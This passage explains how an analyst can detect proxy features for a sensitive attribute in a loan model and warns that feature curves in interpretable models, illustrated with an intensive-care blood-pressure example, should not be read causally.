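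An analyst can also list the stand-ins for each selected feature by replacing it with each rejected feature in turn, refitting, and noting which replacements barely raise the validation error. For the loan model, replacing district with ethnic group raises the error by 2.3%, so a cut-off of 3% would put ethnic group on the list. The list can include only recorded features, and one-for-one replacement misses cases in which several features together stand in for one. To find those cases, the analyst can try to predict the sensitive feature from all the selected ones. District alone identifies an applicant's ethnic group correctly 90% of the time. This accuracy shows how much information about the group is available to the model, but not how much of it affects the model's predictions.

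None of these checks makes a curve causal. In the short loan model, moving out of the district appears to raise an applicant's score by 9.2 points, but the staff would have added only 6. Chang and colleagues likewise say there is no easy way to tell which of their models is more "causally" correct. A more detailed curve doesn't solve the problem. In their dense model of intensive-care deaths, the risk of death rises with systolic blood pressure but dips near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. Read causally, the curve would imply that raising a patient's pressure from just below 175 to just above it makes death less likely, but the benefit more likely comes from the treatment, which has no curve of its own.
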